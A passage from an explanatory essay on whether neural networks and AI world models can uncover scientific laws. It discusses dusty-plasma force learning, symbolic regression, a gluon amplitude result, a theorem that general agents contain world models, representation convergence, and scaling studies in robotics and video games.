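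The rise with pressure was measured at only three pressures, and the number of spheres also changed between them. An earlier conference abstract, Yu, Burton and colleagues' *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, reported a single power of 0.74. The cause of the rise is also unknown, since the most obvious candidate, collisions between ions and gas atoms, should push the power below 1/3. The correction to the screening length is more secure, because other experimenters had already seen that length increase with size.

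People contributed a great deal. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) describes more than a year of weekly meetings to design the networks. In at least one experiment, the networks had to learn from less than a minute of recording. The physicists also chose the formula, interpreted its constants and noticed the conflict with theory. In May 2026 the paper won one of *PNAS*'s six annual Cozzarelli Prizes, according to Emory's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize shows that other scientists value the work, but a second laboratory measuring the charges by another method would be a better test of the result.

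Of the cases here, this is still the closest to a learned model correcting an accepted one. The networks describe the forces in this apparatus better than the standard theory and show where that theory is wrong, but they don't provide a replacement that would cover other plasmas.

### Results from 2026

Most formulas that researchers extracted from networks in 2026 were already known. *SymTorch* (2026), a software package that replaces parts of a network with formulas, recovered the forces between simulated bodies and the equations of a standard chaotic system. For the chaotic system, the formulas again made more accurate predictions than the original network.

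*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) applied a similar method to real galaxies. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies accelerate more than the gravity of the visible matter can explain, and the size of the excess follows a regular pattern. Astronomers disagree about whether the cause is unseen matter or a different law of gravity. The program was given separate estimates of each galaxy's visible components. It found that the acceleration depends on their combined gravitational pull, and it recovered the known pattern. It also confirmed that the data don't single out one formula.

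Two formulas that astronomers already use show why. If g is the acceleration due to visible matter and a₀ is a constant, the actual acceleration could be

g / (1 − e^(−√(g/a₀))) or g (½ + √(¼ + a₀/g)).

With the same a₀, these never differ by more than 5%, while individual measurements scatter by about a third. Averaging many measurements helps, but not if the galaxies' distances or masses are systematically wrong.

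*Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports new formulas for three properties of materials, including resistance to compression, that are simpler and more accurate than earlier ones. The researchers used a language model's knowledge of science to cut the number of candidate formulas by a factor of about 100,000. The formulas came from data and published knowledge, not from interpreting a trained predictor. A search guided by existing science should produce formulas that scientists can interpret, but it may overlook a law that looks unfamiliar.

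The best-documented result credited to language models in theoretical physics concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from its scattering amplitude. A gluon can spin in either of two directions relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. According to a standard argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon is minus. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed that the argument fails for certain alignments of the particles.

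Their formulas for these cases grow quickly, from one term for three gluons to 2, 8 and 32 terms for four, five and six, but the values are simple. For four gluons, the formula is ½(ab + cd), where each letter is +1 or −1, so the answer can only be −1, 0 or 1. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed a short formula for any number of gluons in one special region, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Guevara and colleagues checked this formula by hand with an established method and confirmed that it met several conditions any correct amplitude must satisfy. Two of the five authors represent or work for OpenAI, but any specialist can repeat these checks.

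A later paper, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), cites the result as confirming an earlier conjecture and notes that these amplitudes are still zero in general. The special alignments require complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can produce them. The models found a consequence of the accepted theory that physicists had missed, which is valuable, but they did not change the theory.

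Tests of problem-solving support the same distinction. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that its answers led researchers to find mistakes in some of the experts' solutions. Yale physicists and colleagues examined 250 answers that other tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). These models apply known physics very well. Sky News Arabia also describes a trial in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic and drafted a paper in hours, but people needed weeks to check it.

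### Why there may be no formula to find

Symbolic regression can return a formula even when the network contains no simple law, as it did when it produced five unrelated formulas for the orbit transformer. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the search on new samples and testing the formula outside the range of the data.

A network may also contain a law in a form that nobody can isolate. Lemos and colleagues knew where to look for the law because they had designed one part of their network to calculate forces. In an ordinary transformer, the same calculation could be spread over many layers and mixed with other calculations.

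The built-in assumptions can be wrong, too. Yu and Burton report that their plasma model fails in some conditions because the force between two spheres depends on the others nearby. A network that treats each pair separately can't represent such a force, and any formula taken from it would be misleading.

Sometimes the law exists but is too long for the search to find. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) attributes this to the number of combinations, which grows very quickly when many variables interact at several scales. It proposes building the law in stages, which works only if the intermediate stages are simple enough to recognise.

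Finally, the subject may have no short law at the level we care about, as seems to be true of protein folding. Living cells have thousands of parts whose details are partly accidents of evolution, and the shortest accurate description of such a system may take millions of bits. Any formula that fits on a page would then leave out real structure, so we would have to choose between accuracy and readability.

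### Whether an unreadable model can be better science

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that having a world model is not the same as understanding. One of their examples, from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off chains that test possible factors. A signal runs down one branch if a factor divides 641 and down another if none does.

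Suppose we ask why a certain domino in the first branch never falls. Using a model that tracks every domino, we can answer that its neighbour didn't fall, and explain the neighbour the same way. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but a description of each domino's position wouldn't include that fact.

A defender of world models could reply that "641 is prime" can be one of a model's states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could be evidence against the theory. A reviewer of their paper called this circular, because they had defined world models too narrowly to include the concept of a prime and then faulted the models for lacking it. The objection is a good one when applied to neural networks, since nobody decides in advance what a network will represent. A network trained on many runs of the domino computer might develop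 a signal for primes because the signal improved its predictions, and researchers could look for it with a probe. Gupta and Pruthi accept that AI systems may come to understand things in some other way.

Another reviewer asked whether a network that predicts falling apples has learned gravity in every way that matters, even if the law exists only as millions of internal numbers. People who think models are for prediction and control would say yes. Someone deciding whether to flee a hurricane needs an accurate forecast, and a formula would add nothing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues instead that understanding should come first and that prediction is a way to test and refine it.

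The domino computer suggests that experiments can settle part of this dispute, because knowing what a machine computes and knowing how its parts move support different predictions. Someone who knows that the machine tests for primes can say at once what it will do with 643 or 645, and what an electronic computer running the same test would do. A model that only tracks dominoes has to simulate every case and is no help with the electronic computer. But if a domino gets stuck, that model can predict the result, while knowing about primes is not enough.

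An unreadable model can be better science in the limited sense that its accuracy reveals regularities existing theories miss. Readable models can be wrong, as the standard rule for the charge on dust apparently is. The greater problem with an unreadable model is that its errors are hard to find. Meteorologists recognised the faulty circulation in ECMWF's learned model because they already had a theory of the atmosphere to compare it with. In a field without such a theory, a similar fault could go unnoticed until the forecasts failed.

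## Whether greater capability brings a better model

Many of the systems in the earlier sections are small or already out of date. If more capable systems always have better models of the world, the failures of the orbit transformer and AlphaFold 3 are a poor guide to the future. People who expect this argue that a system can't keep improving its predictions without a better model, and that an agent can't reach difficult goals without one. They also point to signs that separately trained networks become more alike as they improve, as if converging on the same model of reality. Other researchers have built larger networks and measured what happened.

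### Lower prediction error

The argument from prediction error is partly right. Under the logarithmic score, a network's average penalty equals the entropy of the data plus a term that measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. If this term were zero, the network would give the right probabilities in every situation that occurs in the data. A crude rule fails more often on more varied data, so training pushes the network towards a better one.

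Real networks stop short of zero, though, and an average can hide a serious mistake about something rare. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, trained a network to generate matches of Rocket League, a video game in which players drive cars into a ball to score goals. The generated ball bounces correctly during play, but when nobody touches it for a while, it tends to speed up by itself and roll towards a goal, which breaks Newton's first law. The ball is hardly ever at rest in the training matches. Suppose such moments make up a thousandth of the data, and the network gives the correct outcome a 1% chance when it should be certain. This mistake adds less than 0.007 bits to the network's average penalty, so training would do little to correct it.

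Other mistakes don't increase the model's error on the training data. Bots played the training matches, and they almost always boost towards the ball at kickoff. A network can predict these kickoffs equally well whether it learns that the boost button moves the car or that cars speed up at kickoff. When a person plays and doesn't press boost, the generated car sometimes boosts anyway. Hu and colleagues counted around 80 boosts that nobody had commanded in about forty minutes of human play.

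Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, found a similar shortcut in models that answer questions about pictures. They adapted a test that the psychologist Jean Piaget used with children, who often think that pouring water into a thinner glass changes the amount. They filmed 192 changes that left a quantity the same and 192 matched scenes in which the quantity changed. A model that has learned no physics can get the whole first group right by always answering "the same".

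They then replaced the pictures with blank ones for 62 of the models. On questions from the first group, the models gave the correct answer, "the same", 85.7% of the time, compared with only about 60% with the real pictures. On a test with only that group, the models would have scored higher with blank pictures.

Broader data can expose a shortcut that fails on some of the data, as the matched scenes did here, but not one that works on all of it, such as Kepler's ellipses for the orbit transformer. So lower error on varied data is evidence of a better model, but it can't show which of several equally accurate predictors the network has learned.

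### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment. Anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out an approximate version of that model from those choices. Rodney Brooks's view that a robot could do without a model therefore can't be true of such an agent.

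The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two possible actions and that the probabilities of what each action leads to never change.

The agent receives a goal made up of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal may also offer a choice between several sequences of steps, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

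Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives the largest possible error for a few cases.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error in the estimate |
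|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

The depth of the goals an agent can handle matters more than its reliability. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must still have an accurate model if it achieves that rate on goals with thousands of steps. The guarantee is weak in the last row because the error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could know almost nothing about this rare event. For a nearly perfect agent that can handle deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

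The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and we want to find this out by watching a robot. We tell the robot that it will push the door nine times and that its first action must commit it to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. If r is 2, "more than 2" has a 54% chance, so a perfect robot chooses it. If r is 3, "at most 3" has a 73% chance, so the robot switches. We can infer from this switch that the door opens on between 29% and 39% of pushes. With 99 pushes, the robot switches when r is 30, and the range narrows to between 29.9% and 30.9%. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are nearly equal, which makes the switching point less clear and the estimate less precise.

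Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was no more than 4%. This suggests that the result doesn't require an agent to do well on every goal, though even a simple video game has far more than 20 states.

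They also proved that the result fails for agents whose goals must be met in a single step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal. It can choose the better of two medicines every time without knowing whether that medicine cures 90% of patients or 20%. Even if its choices are perfect, an observer can't use them to put useful limits on the probabilities.

The theorem leaves open most of what we want to know about a scientific model. It assumes that the agent can fully observe a given set of states, while much of science consists of finding out which hidden quantities matter. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. The theorem also doesn't show how the agent represents its knowledge, or even that it uses a model to plan. A recovered model is a table of probabilities,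 which might correspond to Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses or a very large collection of separate rules.

The agent's goals also limit what it must know. The theorem assumes an agent that can pursue goals involving any state. If a robot's goals never depend on the colour of a wall, it can succeed at all of them without learning how paint fades. Even an agent that can reach every goal in one environment may not know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Such knowledge is closer to what Newton's law provides.

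The theorem also doesn't prove that anyone can build such an agent. It shows that broad, long-term competence requires an accurate model of what the goals depend on, so if AI systems achieve that competence in a field such as biology, we can infer that they have such a model.

### Networks that become more alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato, who thought that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as saying that there is an ideal representation that reflects the true statistical structure of the world, and that networks approach it as they grow and improve. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text might discover the same underlying structure, because a photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it both depend on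 the same dog and beach.

To test this, researchers can check whether two networks treat the same things as similar. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, we find the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly to it, then do the same for the captions in a language model. If the two lists share three of their ten items on average, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

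*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) applied the idea to scientific models. It compared models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that their representations became more alike as their performance improved, across different kinds of input and model designs.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict the effects of actions. They trained seven versions on each of five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing a block. Every version used the same design for its predictor but a different fixed vision network to process the images. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks, but most became more alike as training continued. The researchers also joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, and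 for several pairs the combined model still planned well.

One version, which used an older type of vision network called ResNet, did not converge with the others. It was also the worst at planning, succeeding at pushing the block 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the best version. This fits the idea that good models converge, but the different design of its vision network could also explain why it didn't converge. All seven versions learned from the same data with the same training goal, so we would expect some similarity even if they weren't approaching the truth.

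Some of the evidence for convergence came from measures that favour large networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common measures give positive scores to unrelated representations, and that these scores rise with the number of values used to represent each item. For example, if two networks represented each of 1,000 items by 1,000 random numbers, one popular measure would put their similarity at about 0.5. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

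To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture had the wrong caption, and measured the scores that arose by chance. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

Even this narrower claim is in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the comparison between local and overall similarity also changed the type of measure. The local measure used only which items are related, while the overall measures also used numerical distances, so the difference between their results may not be due to scale. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the similarity between vision and language models has stopped rising among recent language models that do better on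 reasoning tests. The two kinds of model match well on broad categories but less well within them. Both may group dogs together, for example, but differ on which two dogs are most alike. More detailed captions improved the match, but only up to a point.

The larger problem is that networks can agree and still be wrong, because they learned from the same kind of data and share its errors. Four of the five datasets in the study of matter contain structures calculated with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, so models trained on them could converge on the approximation. Convergence would be much stronger evidence if the networks had learned from independent measurements and then agreed on something that scientists didn't already know but could check.

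### Measured effects of size

The most detailed evidence on model size comes from robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of joint-embedding models, the type LeCun favours, ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. All the models used the same vision network to summarise the camera images, and only the part that predicts the next summary varied in size. The training data included 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot.

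The researchers measured the error of nine-step rollouts in scenes that were not in the training data. The best error for a given amount of computing followed the formula

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is the error that would remain however large C became, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters. It then predicted the errors of the two larger models, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001.

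By this formula, raising C from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations removes slightly less than half of the error above E on recordings of a real robot. Raising it from 10²² to 10²³ removes about two-thirds of the remaining excess, but by then the total error is within a few percent of E. Zholus and colleagues conclude that they have nearly exhausted their data and that further progress will probably need more varied recordings, not just larger models. But E fell when they trained the models on longer rollouts and sharper pictures, so it is not a fixed limit set by the world.

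Lower error also brought new abilities. At about 10²⁰ operations, models learned to move the robot's arm to a chosen position, and at about three times that, they learned to do so while holding an object. Reaching around an obstacle improved sharply at about 10²¹ operations. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². On a real robot, the model with 8 billion parameters lifted an object in 50% of attempts, compared with 30% for the model half its size.

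Size alone didn't produce these gains. When the researchers trained on two-step rollouts, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion at reaching around the obstacle. Larger models consistently did better only after training on ten-step rollouts. With an earlier version of the vision network, performance also didn't improve predictably with size.

The Rocket League study looked more directly at what larger networks represent. Hu and colleagues trained five networks with between 100 million and 5 billion parameters on the same matches, then used linear probes to read the ball's position from their internal activity. The error fell with each increase in size, from 2,130 of the game's distance units to 1,448. This is still large, since the pitch is about 10,000 units long and the ball less than 200 wide. The networks draw the ball more accurately than that, so they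 probably hold its position in a form that a linear probe can't read well. The two largest networks also generated video of about the same quality, which suggests that the data had become the limit here too.

The conservation study by Luo and colleagues seems to contradict these results. The 112 models they tested scored between about 20% and 69%. Guessing would give 33%, and six human participants averaged 98%. Model size explained only 1.9% of the variation in scores on scenes where the quantity stayed the same, and 23.9% on scenes where it changed.

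| | RoboJEPA | Rocket League | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 22 million to 8 billion | 100 million to 5 billion | 1 to 76 billion |
| Same design and training data at every size? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What training rewards | Predicting the effects of a robot's actions | Predicting the next frames of a game | Mainly, answering in words about pictures |
| Measure | Error of a nine-step prediction | Error in reading the ball's position | Correct answers to questions |
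| Effect of size | Error falls along a smooth curve | Error falls at every step | Little or moderate |

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers compared models. Zholus and Hu each varied the size of one kind of network and kept almost everything else the same. Luo's models came from many developers, who used different data and training methods, and these differences can hide an effect of size. *Principia* compared models within families, and the larger video generator in each pair scored higher overall.

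The networks' training also differed in how much it required them to learn about physical change. A model that predicts a robot's next camera image is wrong whenever it gets an object's movement wrong, but one that answers questions about pictures can often do well by recognising what is in them. Luo and colleagues found that when one question-answering model missed a change in quantity, it had given more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones. Giving the models more frames didn't reliably help.

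The conservation test was also the only one designed to stop models from doing well by favouring one answer. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (a correlation of −0.51), as we would expect if many of them favoured one answer. Luo and colleagues therefore counted how often a model got both scenes in a matched pair right. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs, and 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 33%. These were among the most capable models of 2025, so general capability may matter more here than the number of parameters.

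Luo and colleagues suggest that size only makes models more likely to say that a quantity has changed, but their figures don't establish this. If this were the only effect, larger models should have done clearly worse on the scenes in which nothing changed, but size made hardly any difference there. A modest real improvement fits the results at least as well.

These studies support the claim that larger networks model the world better when their training rewards accurate modeling and the data are sufficient, but they give little support to the idea that larger networks do so automatically. None compared the networks with a scientific model, so they don't show how large a network would have to be to outperform one.

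### Limits on any modeller

Richens and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion from their theorem. If an agent can be generally capable only where it can learn an accurate model, then whatever prevents learning also limits the agent. The obstacles they mention include complexity, hidden common causes and a shortage of data. Human scientists face these too, so they don't rule out AI overtaking human science, but they are a reason why greater intelligence might not bring a proportionate improvement in the model.

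Missing measurements are the clearest limit on what greater capability can achieve, because cleverer analysis cannot decide between theories that fit all the existing records equally well. In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe looked for the small yearly shift in the stars that should occur if the Earth goes around the Sun. He found none and took this as evidence that the Earth stands still. His measurements were accurate to about one arcminute. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift for a nearby star at about a third of an arcsecond, almost 200 times smaller and too small for any analysis of Brahe's records to reveal.

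The same records also support the opposite view, because Kepler used them to discover that the planets move in ellipses. The evidence was already there for anyone who could analyse it well enough. Existing data in biology or medicine may also contain many discoveries that need only better analysis, and a system that can read and compare all the data has an advantage in finding them. We don't know how many there are, and we can't infer it from the fact that an ideal reasoner would find them all.

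When existing records can't answer a question, someone has to do an experiment, and faster thinking can't always shorten it. The most direct test of whether a drug helps patients live for another ten years takes ten years. An early sign, such as the level of a protein in the blood, may predict the result, but researchers have to establish that link in patients they have already followed long enough to see the outcome.

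The best reply is that a capable system would need fewer experiments because it would choose them better. Suppose one of 1,024 possible laws is correct. A scientist who tests them one at a time might need 1,023 experiments. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining laws, ten are enough. In the pendulum example, one large swing was far more informative than twenty small ones. But there may be no experiment that divides the possibilities so neatly, and the correct law may not be among those being considered.

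A capable system could also design better instruments, as telescope makers did in the two centuries between Brahe and Bessel. This could remove some limits that now look permanent. People or robots would still have to build the instruments, and a particle accelerator or a space telescope takes years to build and costs billions of dollars, so construction might limit the pace of discovery more than thinking does.

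Computation is a different kind of limit, because even a correct model can require too much of it to run. Halving the width of a weather model's grid cells requires four times as many columns of air and about twice as many time steps, or roughly eight times the computation. Going from 9 kilometres to 1 would take over 700 times as much. The problem is worse in quantum mechanics, where an exact description of 300 particles with two states each generally requires 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

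Learned models partly solve this, since those for weather and protein shapes need far less computing to run than physical simulations. Both work because the answer is simpler than the process that produces it, which may not be true of every system. For some systems, prediction has a proven limit. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The rules are simple, but mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Chaos also limits forecasts of systems such as the weather, even when the model is perfect.
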